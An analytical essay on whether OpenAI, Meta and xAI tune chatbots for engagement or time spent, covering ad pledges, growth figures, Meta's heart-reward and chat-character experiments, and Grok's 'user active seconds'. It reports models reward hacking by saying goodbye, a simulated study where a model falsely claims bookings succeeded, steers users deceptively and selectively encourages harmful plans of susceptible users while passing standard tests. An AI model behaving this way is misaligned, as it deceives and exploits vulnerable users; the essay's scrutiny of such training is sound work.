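In early December Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to improve ChatGPT even if this delayed other projects, including advertising, and his memo asked for "better use of user signals". In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann quotes another line from the memo: "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena". He took all this as a plan to boost engagement even if it meant more sycophancy.

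The quoted words support only the narrower conclusion that Altman was asking staff to pursue user approval, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o, rather than time spent. LM Arena ranks models by visitors' choices between answers, so prolonging a conversation does not improve a model's ranking. Being agreeable may improve it, and could also lengthen conversations once the same model is in ChatGPT.

### The advertising pledge

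OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. On 16 January 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, announced that the company would soon test ads in the United States for adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles. The first four are that advertising should serve OpenAI's mission, that ads should not influence answers, that advertisers should not see conversations or buy users' data, and that users should be able to turn personalization off and to avoid ads altogether by paying. The fifth, headed "Long-term value", rewords the August statement as "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Simo added that OpenAI puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

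The January pledge uses "optimize" instead of "measure success by." The new verb covers more of an engineer's work, and an engineer who trained a model to lengthen sessions would plainly break the pledge. But it gives executives more freedom to record minutes, publish them and welcome an increase, provided nobody is trying to cause one. Simo's principles also don't mention whether users return daily or weekly, so OpenAI remained free to optimize for that.

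Two days later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, explained in a post why the company values regular use. She wrote that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", usage becomes "deeper and more persistent", and that this predictability strengthens the company's finances. Deeper use might mean harder tasks or more of them. When OpenAI published data on ChatGPT's adoption in June 2026, it described use as having "deepened" because people came more often and for a wider range of tasks. OpenAI presents more use per person as good news in both documents, though it doesn't call for longer sessions in either.

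The ads test began in February. In an update of 26 March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users dismissed few ads. It also announced that it would extend the pilot to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI seems to have used trust as a guardrail, expanding advertising because its measures of trust had not fallen, which is consistent with ranking trust above revenue. However, the update did not define those measures or specify how large a fall would have stopped the expansion. It also did not report whether people who saw ads spent more or less time on ChatGPT than people who did not.

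### Figures for investors

While preparing the ads test, OpenAI was also explaining ChatGPT's slower growth to investors. Its leaders told them that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had sped growth up again in early 2026, The Information reported. These updates had given the model a warmer personality and made it better at workplace tasks. Because both changes arrived together, growth figures alone can't show how much the warmth contributed.

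The strength of the revival is also doubtful. The table combines The Information's figure for early 2026 with the milestones in TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

| Date | Weekly active users | Average gain per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | 910 million | 28 million |
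| July 2026 | about 1 billion | 18 million |

Growth may well have sped up in January without showing up in milestones this far apart. But the average gain from February to July was smaller than in the winter before. Competition is one likely reason, and a product that already reaches one in eight people online has fewer potential users left to gain. Both would also have slowed growth after August 2025, regardless of GPT-5's personality.

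Which measure shapes the model, though, depends more on what OpenAI's leaders believe revived growth than on what actually did. They told the people who finance the company that a warmer model had helped. Executives who believe this have a reason to approve the next warm model, and they were under pressure to do so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that missing the target of a billion weekly users and several monthly sales targets raised concern inside OpenAI about paying for its computing infrastructure. OpenAI had also told investors to expect 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, three times the number it had in early 2026.

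Unlike these figures, the ones in OpenAI's announcement of 31 March 2026 include time spent. Reporting that it had raised $122 billion, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT's "product momentum shows up in the numbers". It cited more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, and said ChatGPT had six times the visits and four times the total time spent of the next largest AI app. ChatGPT's time was also four times that of "all others combined". If "all others" excludes the next largest app, people spent about two-thirds of their chatbot time on ChatGPT.

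In describing itself to investors, OpenAI presented time spent as a sign of success less than eight months after writing that it did not measure success that way. This contradicts its earlier statement, but it does not show that engineers ever had a target for time spent. A finance team could have taken the flattering comparison from market research.

The same figures also partly favour OpenAI. If the next largest app is the same one in both comparisons, ChatGPT had six times as many visits but only four times as many minutes, so its average visit was about two-thirds as long. That is consistent with a chatbot that helps people without prolonging their visits, although it could also mean that ChatGPT's users ask simpler questions.

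### Teenagers' minutes

OpenAI treats long use as a risk for teenagers. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT that applies automatically to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software judges to be under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises break reminders and a rule that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), and parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

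OpenAI promised to "measure and publish what we are learning", and on 7 October it released its first report on teenagers' use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

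The low average can include a few very heavy users. Suppose that on a given day 2% of teenage users spent three hours on ChatGPT and the average for all teenage users was 15 minutes. The 2% would account for 3.6 of those 15 minutes, or about a quarter of the total time. Among a million teenage users, they would number 20,000. The true share may be smaller, since OpenAI gave both numbers as upper limits.

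The result for reminders is harder to interpret because it lacks a comparison group. Someone who has been chatting for an hour and a half may be about to stop anyway. If such conversations end at a steady rate, 39% would end within five minutes without any reminder if they had an average of 10 minutes left, and 15% would if they had an average of 30. The reminder may therefore have had a large effect or a small one. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of users, though some parents might reasonably object.

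Spending little time with a chatbot also does not make it safe, because a conversation about suicide can go badly wrong in well under 15 minutes. On the day OpenAI published its figures, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Testers had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent accounts received no alert. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have been over by then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough.

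The report shows that OpenAI records minutes per user and studies how long sessions last, so the August 2025 statement can't mean that the company ignores time spent. In March OpenAI presented a high total for all users as a sign of momentum, and in October it presented a low figure for teenagers as reassuring. The two figures are compatible, because a product can have very many users who each stay briefly.

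### Rewards, releases and goals

If OpenAI's statement is about training, it means that no reward signal includes minutes of use. The evidence mildly supports this. OpenAI has acknowledged a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes, and newspaper sources add choices between side-by-side responses. None of the accounts mentions a reward for session length. This omission is some evidence that there wasn't one, because the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of them critical of the company, and a reward for keeping people online would have been an obvious thing to tell a reporter. It is weaker evidence about models released after those interviews. Even without such a reward, training on approval ratings could have produced HH's tendency to prolong conversations.

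The statement could also mean that OpenAI does not use time spent to choose between finished versions of a model. There is little public information about this. OpenAI has not specified whether the "usage patterns" in its A/B tests include time spent. Simo's pledge would rule out choosing a version this way if "optimize" covers deciding what to release as well as training, but OpenAI didn't define the word.

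Choosing models by daily return would also select for time spent if the two are positively correlated. If the effects on return and on minutes had a correlation of 0.5 across ten candidate models, the one with the best return would, on average, be about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean in minutes, even if nobody at the company had looked at minutes. That correlation is hypothetical, and the real one could be negative if the most useful models also finish fastest. OpenAI has the data to calculate the real correlation but has not published it.

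The statement is fairly well supported as a claim about company goals. The targets that have become public are for weekly users, daily users and, since December 2026, revenue. Reporters have not found a target for time spent, but they described only one of the several goals in the Code Orange memo, so the others might have included one. In its March announcement, OpenAI counted time spent as evidence of success, which contradicts the literal wording of the August 2025 statement. However, the announcement doesn't show that any team was working to increase time spent.

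### Subscriptions, advertising and Hitzig's resignation

The broadest version of the claim is that OpenAI has no incentive to increase time spent. The company came close to making it in August 2025, when it wrote that its goals are aligned with its users' because people whom ChatGPT "genuinely helps" will subscribe for the long term. The economics of a single message show how far this was true, and what advertising changed:

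profit from one more message = (chance that it carries an ad × revenue per ad) − cost of answering it

Without ads, the first term is zero and every extra message costs OpenAI money. A subscriber who gets an answer in one message is more profitable than one who needs ten, as long as both renew. This is the main economic difference between a subscription chatbot and an ad-funded social network, and OpenAI's argument is strong on this point.

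The argument has two weaknesses, even without considering ads. First, only about one in 18 weekly users was a subscriber in March 2026, so for most users the incentive depended on the hope that they would pay later. Second, subscriptions reward attachment as well as usefulness. Someone who renews because the chatbot feels like a friend brings in as much revenue as someone who renews because it saves them an hour a day. When users mourned GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying customers, which was a sensible way to keep subscribers whether or not the model was good for them. OpenAI had reason to worry about losing subscribers, since Bloomberg Law lists defections among its continuing problems.

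OpenAI can now make more money when users who see ads send more messages. Friar wrote that OpenAI can deliver useful AI for "cents per million tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). At 50 cents per million, an answer of 500 tokens costs 0.025 cents. If an ad brought in 2 cents, an invented but plausible figure, it would pay for 80 such answers, so additional messages would be profitable if more than one in 80 carried an ad. Long conversations and stronger models cost more per answer, so a larger share of messages would often need to carry ads.

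The design of the ads limits this incentive. OpenAI planned to place them below answers when it has a relevant sponsored product, and to keep them away from users under 18 and from topics such as health, mental health and politics. A long conversation about a divorce might therefore earn nothing, while two minutes on hotels in Santa Fe could earn something. By contrast, a social network can show ads during almost any minute of scrolling. Still, a person who talks to ChatGPT every night is also likely to ask it about hotels, and the rules for placing ads may change. On its page about the ads test, OpenAI wrote that it would add other "formats, objectives and buying models" over time.

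A column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) four days after the announcement argued that the promise about time spent would be harder to keep than the ones about separate ads and private data. An advertising business loses little by keeping those two, according to the column, because simple banner ads still make money for Facebook and LinkedIn, and Meta prospered after Apple restricted its access to personal data in 2021. Such a business does want more of people's time, so it gives up more by promising not to seek it.

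The plan's best-known critic is Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet who resigned from OpenAI in the week the ads test began. In her two years there, she had helped shape how the company built and priced its models and had guided early safety policies. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, Hitzig (2026) accepts that AI is expensive to run and does not call advertising unethical. She expected the first ads in ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* recounts, at first promised strong data protection and then weakened it step by step under pressure from its advertising business.

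OpenAI's good early results therefore don't refute her argument. She predicted them, and stable trust metrics in the first two months can't show whether the rules will last. Her experience with pricing makes her well informed about incentives, but the passage about overriding the rules is a forecast, not a report of a decision she saw. The Decoder also relays a charge that OpenAI already optimizes for user engagement and makes the chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings. The history of HH and the Code Orange target largely support this charge if engagement means daily return and approval, but no published evidence supports it if engagement means minutes of use.

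The temptation Hitzig described was still small in March 2026. The ads pilot had reached an annual rate of just over $100 million, or about 0.4% of OpenAI's total revenue of $2 billion a month. Breaking a public promise for that would have been foolish. The temptation would grow if advertising reached a tenth or a third of revenue, and in December 2026 OpenAI made expected future revenue the measure its staff should pursue.

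Hitzig proposed three alternatives: using income from business customers to subsidize everyone else, giving independent bodies real power over how OpenAI uses people's data, and forming data cooperatives on a Swiss model. Only the subsidy would remove OpenAI's reason to want more messages from free users, because the other two govern data and would not change the income from each ad. The subsidy is plausible, since businesses already supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue by March 2026. But OpenAI would have to pay for hundreds of millions of free users with money it also needs for computing, while its competitors could still sell ads.

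## Meta: published experiments in training for reactions and engagement

OpenAI has disclosed some of the signals it uses but almost no results from its experiments with them. Researchers at Meta have published their experiments, including reward weights, A/B tests and failures. One team trained Meta AI to attract more heart reactions. Another spent more than a year tuning the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger so that people would come back more often and write more.

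### Early experiments with conversation length

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had already tried something similar. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot talk to it longer and return more often. They added a small scoring model without changing the chatbot. For each message from a user, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

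Chai trained the scoring model on records of earlier conversations, so the company didn't need to hire raters. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking afterward, and another did so unless the user pressed the button for a different reply. Chai tested these two versions, a combination of them, and the plain chatbot on separate groups of new users for 30 days.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
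|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that conversations grew by up to 70% and that this raised retention by more than 30%. The 30-day test doesn't support that link. The version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17%. Avoiding replies that users would reject raised retention twice as much as prolonging the conversation did, and barely lengthened conversations. Data from Microsoft's older chatbot Zo also suggest that length is a poor measure of retention. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, although this is only a correlation.

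In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University examined how such signals change a chatbot's manner. They used 3.1 million replies from Meta's experimental BlenderBot to train several scoring models, each on a different sign of success. Each model then picked the draft it scored highest out of 20.

Picking the drafts most likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, perhaps because people answer back when provoked. Picking the drafts most likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words cut those shares to 8.5% and 6%, though insincere messages rose slightly, from 20% to 22.5%. Human judges preferred the version based on joyful replies to the original chatbot, but did not prefer the version based on any reply. All versions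 used the same chatbot and data, so the differences came from the choice of signal or from chance. This is unusually direct evidence that a measure can change a chatbot's behaviour, although the researchers did not test the new versions on live users.

### Hearts as one reward among three

Han and colleagues ran a live test on Meta AI. They had chosen hearts partly for their link with retention, and hearts predicted retention better than thumbs-up did. New users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-up. This doesn't show that hearts make people return, since someone who already likes Meta AI will probably both give hearts and come back.

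To build the predictor, the team collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation, and chose them so that 10% had a heart instead of the usual 0.1%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to estimate the probability of a heart from the text. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of Meta's model had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts those versions produced in A/B tests. However, it was bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users rarely react warmly to being refused.

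The researchers used this predictor as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, which were both based on expert annotators' judgments. They trained three versions of a larger model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
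|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that every prompt is independent, but one user can leave many hearts.

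Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the Bradley–Terry formula can convert the gaps in score into preference rates. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that trained annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Users gave the aggressive version 28% more hearts, even though annotators would have found it somewhat less helpful.

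The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though replies stayed about the same length. The largest gains in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also showed **reward hacking**, raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, it answered with a farewell, and it did so again after each further message. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the moderate version, but the share of its replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled.

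These farewells can explain only a little of the gain. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If the new farewells were equally likely to get one, having them in an extra 2% of messages would raise total hearts by about 2%, leaving about 26 of the 28 percentage points unexplained. Most of those presumably came from the warmer tone. Whether that tone was also reward hacking depends on whether it made users better off, which hearts don't measure.

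Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A chatbot that asks fewer questions and says goodbye sooner probably has shorter conversations, so training on approval can reduce time spent. OpenAI's Model Behavior team noticed the opposite in HH, which seemed too eager to prolong conversations. The difference may come from how people used the feedback buttons. People on Meta AI used hearts to end a chat, and a signal given mid-conversation would not train a model to end conversations.

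Han and colleagues did not report retention for the three groups, but the correlation they found implies almost no effect. If their ratio counts hearts per message, the aggressive version raised it by about 0.03 percentage points, which would correspond to a 0.02% rise in the odds of retention, too small for any practical A/B test to detect. They suggest that counting hearts only when an answer already scores high on helpfulness might fix the problem of farewells, but they had not tried this.

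### Tuning chat characters for engagement

Engagement was the stated goal of the work on chat characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and share in Meta's apps. The team tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by the following spring.

After each release, the team gathered recent conversations, filtered out private and unsafe material, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair, and the team trained reward models to predict these choices. The team then generated new replies to users' recent messages, trained the model on the highest-scoring ones, and tuned it further with reinforcement learning. Finally, they compared the new model with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with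 10% of traffic in each group.

The reward models were necessary because developers can't calculate how a small adjustment to a model would change next week's usage. The A/B tests measured usage itself, in two ways:

engagement breadth = average, over all users, of (periods in which the user was active ÷ periods in the test)

engagement depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

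The paper's appendix gives daily participation and "total sends" as examples, so the periods are probably days and depth probably counts messages. Breadth would then measure how many days users are active. If users are active two days a week on average, an 8.8% increase in breadth would bring them to about 2.2 days. Depth is closer to time spent, but measured in messages instead of minutes.

Depth, like the ratio of daily to weekly users, can rise when light users leave. Breadth would fall in that case because it averages over everyone in the test, so a company needs to read the two measures together, as Meta did.

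| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
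| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

The last column gives the share of users' prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Their detailed results show that seven versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, and only four improved both by more than the margin of error.

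The gains are still large. If each one lasted and built on those before it, users of V15 would have been active on about 21% more days than users of V7, and those who sent any messages would have sent about 74% more. But a week is a short test, and people may use a new model more because it is new. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that users change what they ask in response to a model's earlier replies. A model's results can therefore improve because its replies lead people to make more of the requests it handles well, even if it doesn't handle any request better.

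Some of the early gains also had little to do with how the characters talked. Letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7% in V9, which was that version's entire gain. The main source of V10's gain was a feature that let characters send pictures unasked.

V12 had the highest reward model score but did worst with users. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat win rates above 65% as a warning and write that V13 to V15 stayed within that limit, but their own figures put V14 at 68.1%. V14 also had the largest breadth gain of any version, and V11 did very well despite exceeding the limit. A better warning sign in V12 was the disagreement between tests, since the reward model preferred V12 only 43.7% of the time on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

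The team also built predictors of user behaviour, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. It decided not to use these as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings would learn not to ask clarifying questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common, and the team feared a repeat of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Ratings varied so much between types of conversation that a predictor could score well by recognizing romantic role-play instead of judging the reply. The team used the two most reliable predictors only to help rank candidate replies for the training examples.

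Despite this caution about clicks, the training still favored engagement, because annotators were told to pick the more engaging reply. Meta also used engagement to choose its training method, switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm after an A/B test in which the new one raised breadth by 1.5%. Paleka had suspected that companies select changes by usage without putting usage into the reward, and this is a documented case. However, Meta did not select strictly by usage, since the researchers count V12 among their deployed versions.

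A model can also pick up habits that no reward encourages. The team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. An outsider who notices a habit in a chatbot therefore can't safely infer that the company rewarded it.

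Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, preachiness, repeated phrases and how well replies followed a character's instructions, and most of these improved. The share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. Their metrics did not cover flattery or emotional dependence, and they did not examine whether people who sent more messages were better off. More use is decent evidence that people enjoy characters meant for entertainment, but it is weaker evidence when someone talks to a character because they are lonely.

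### Simulated users and a susceptible minority

Neither Meta team reported whether its new versions harmed vulnerable users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that possibility without putting anyone at risk, by simulating the users. They trained a small, safety-tuned Llama model on feedback from a second language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the model more likely to write replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations, and the researchers repeated the process many times.

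The four settings were talking about a personal problem, booking a ticket, asking whether to try something risky, and discussing politics. At first, every simulated user would reward some kind of bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medicine from work was a clever plan. When the booking system failed out of the user's sight, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

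Real users are not all like that, so in the setting about personal problems, the researchers made only some users susceptible. These users' profiles, which the model could read, described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A simple calculation shows why so few are enough. Let p be the share of susceptible users. If the model can't tell who they are, a harmful reply pays off on average only when:

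p × gain with susceptible users > (1 − p) × loss with the others

If 2% of users are susceptible, the gain from each of them would have to be 49 times the loss from each of the others. If the model can identify the susceptible users, it loses nothing with the others, and p no longer matters. The clue can be unrelated to a user's character. In one variation, susceptible users differed only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

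Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Such nudges were harder for the judge to spot, even though the researchers had told it to look for hidden errors.

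Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved some scores without making the model much safer with the users it had learned to target.

### From simulated users to a live product

The simulation was harsher than Meta's training in several ways. In the main experiments, the model learned only from user feedback, whereas Han and colleagues gave hearts at most 23% of the total weight. The booking system always failed, and users who took the risky advice always had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Every simulated conversation also received a rating. On Meta AI, only one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the data would contain far fewer examples of a pattern limited to 2% of users.

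But susceptible people may be overrepresented in those data. Hearts cluster in companionship chats, and if 2% of users gave hearts five times as often as everyone else, they would give about 9% of all hearts. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations also have the kind of personal detail the simulated model used. Han and colleagues' predictor took up to ten earlier turns as input, which may be enough to recognize someone who wants reassurance.

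Newer models may need less training to behave this way. In *CogManip* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted toward tactics of emotional control when instructed to pursue goals such as prolonging the dialogue or making the user more dependent. The experiment used instructions rather than rewards, but it suggests that a model can already use these tactics before any training on user feedback. Such training would then only have to make them more frequent.

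Evidence from real users best supports the general part of the concern, that training on approval can cause unwanted behavior. It made Meta AI say goodbye too often, and a thumbs-up reward contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. None of these studies shows a live product singling out vulnerable people. The published A/B tests could easily have missed such behavior, because if a new version began to encourage harmful plans in half of its conversations with a susceptible 2% of users, the overall rate of harmful answers would rise by only one percentage point. Meta would have to compare the versions separately among users who seem dependent on the chatbot, and read a sample of their conversations, to find such an effect.

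### How much of Meta the papers cover

Meta's papers show that a company can tune a chatbot for reactions, daily return and message counts, and that these figures then rise in randomized tests on real users. They show much less about the assistants Meta offers today. Han and colleagues did not report whether Meta released any of their three versions to everyone. The latest model in the published work on characters dates from March 2025. Meta also had a chatbot called Muse by November 2026, when Cole (2026) wrote about its role-play in *No One Is Like This*. None of Meta's papers covers Muse.

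Three of Nie's co-authors have since moved to OpenAI or xAI, so people there know the method, but the papers aren't evidence that those companies or any others outside Meta use it. They show only that it's possible. Practice varied even within Meta. Han's team used a predictor of users' reactions in reinforcement learning, while Nie's team left theirs out because they considered it too easy to game.

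## xAI: "user active seconds" for Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and other leading labs. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that Musk had pressed staff since May 2025 to make the Grok chatbot more popular. In meeting after meeting, he reportedly championed a metric called **user active seconds**, which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. OpenAI says it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent, and Meta's team for chat characters tracked how many days people were active and how much they wrote.

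The article gave no formula for the metric. "Active" suggests that xAI left out time when the app was open but idle. It is unclear whether the count included time spent reading a reply or waiting for Grok to generate an image. If waiting counted, slower servers would have improved the score.

### Documents and unnamed employees

The Post had documents for some of its claims and only anonymous sources for others, including the metric.

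| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Musk championed user active seconds | Two unnamed people |
| xAI asked staff to accept exposure to sexual and disturbing content | A copy of the waiver; two former employees |
| xAI instructed its companion characters to hold users' attention | Source code from Grok's website, which the Post verified |
| By summer 2025, xAI had dropped its advice that staff skip sexual material when reviewing | Two unnamed people |
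| Safety teams at X warned that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images | Two unnamed people |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone | One unnamed person's estimate |

Three people spoke on the record about related matters, but not about the metric. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described how unusual Grok's image tools were. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said that AI companies want to show growing user bases. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with Musk, said that he is closely involved in Grok's programming and outputs. Dodds notes in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that St. Clair has also sued xAI over images of herself.

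Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. Musk had said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. The company gave a fuller reply when Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. It called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections after "bad actors" misused the tool (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Neither statement addresses user active seconds.

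### Companions and looser rules

Weeks after Musk returned to xAI's offices, the company released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Ani's instructions told the model to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be extremely jealous. Another companion's instructions suggested that it "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. These instructions are the strongest evidence in the investigation that xAI wanted to prolong conversations, because the aim is explicit in them and they don't depend on anyone's memory. A developer can add such an instruction in an afternoon, without a reward signal, and *CogManip* found that an instruction to prolong the dialogue can be enough to shift a model toward emotional control.

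xAI also changed the material it used to train Grok. The company employs hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs to train it. It originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. An employee who worked on audio said the team later trained Grok regularly on sexually explicit conversations. None of the Post's sources said, however, that xAI rewarded answers for adding active seconds or used that measure to choose between versions of the model.

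In December 2025, xAI added its image editor to X (formerly Twitter) for anyone with an account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that has long criticized Musk, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI then limited image generation to paying users and said it would block requests to undress people where the results are illegal.

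The lawsuits allege a commercial motive, but not specifically that the companies wanted more of people's time. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. A company could do that to gain users even if it never measured how long they stay. New Mexico, which sued Musk personally on 1 December 2026, accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings (Singh, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*).

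### "Unregretted" minutes at Twitter

Musk favoured time as a measure well before Grok existed. In December 2022, two months after buying Twitter, he said many people had told him they spent two hours on TikTok and regretted it. He wanted Twitter to maximize "unregretted" user minutes. Gizmodo's *No Regrets* quotes him telling a conference the following April that the aim was "total user minutes, unregretted", rather than the total number of users. Gogarty and Seavey (2023), in *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter*, quote him calling this "the metric that matters most".

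The adjective was an attempt to build wellbeing into a measure of use. Minutes record what people did, while regret records what they think of it afterward. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes they had gone to bed adds to time spent but not to unregretted time:

unregretted minutes = total minutes × share of those minutes that users do not regret

The company can measure the first factor from its logs, but it has to ask people about the second. Twitter could have picked sessions at random and asked users the next day whether they wished they had spent less time on the app, since someone absorbed in an argument may regret the time only later. The survey would still miss people who regretted their time so much that they had deleted the app.

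X does not appear to have published a method for measuring regret. Gogarty and Seavey, who work for Media Matters, an advocacy group critical of Musk, wrote in May 2023 that it was unclear how he measured regret or even what the metric meant. That month Musk polled users, but he asked how their feed compared with six months earlier, not whether they regretted their time there. Gizmodo reports that 49.5% said it was better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse. These add up to more than 100%, so at least one figure is wrong. The poll also counted only people who were still on Twitter and chose to vote.

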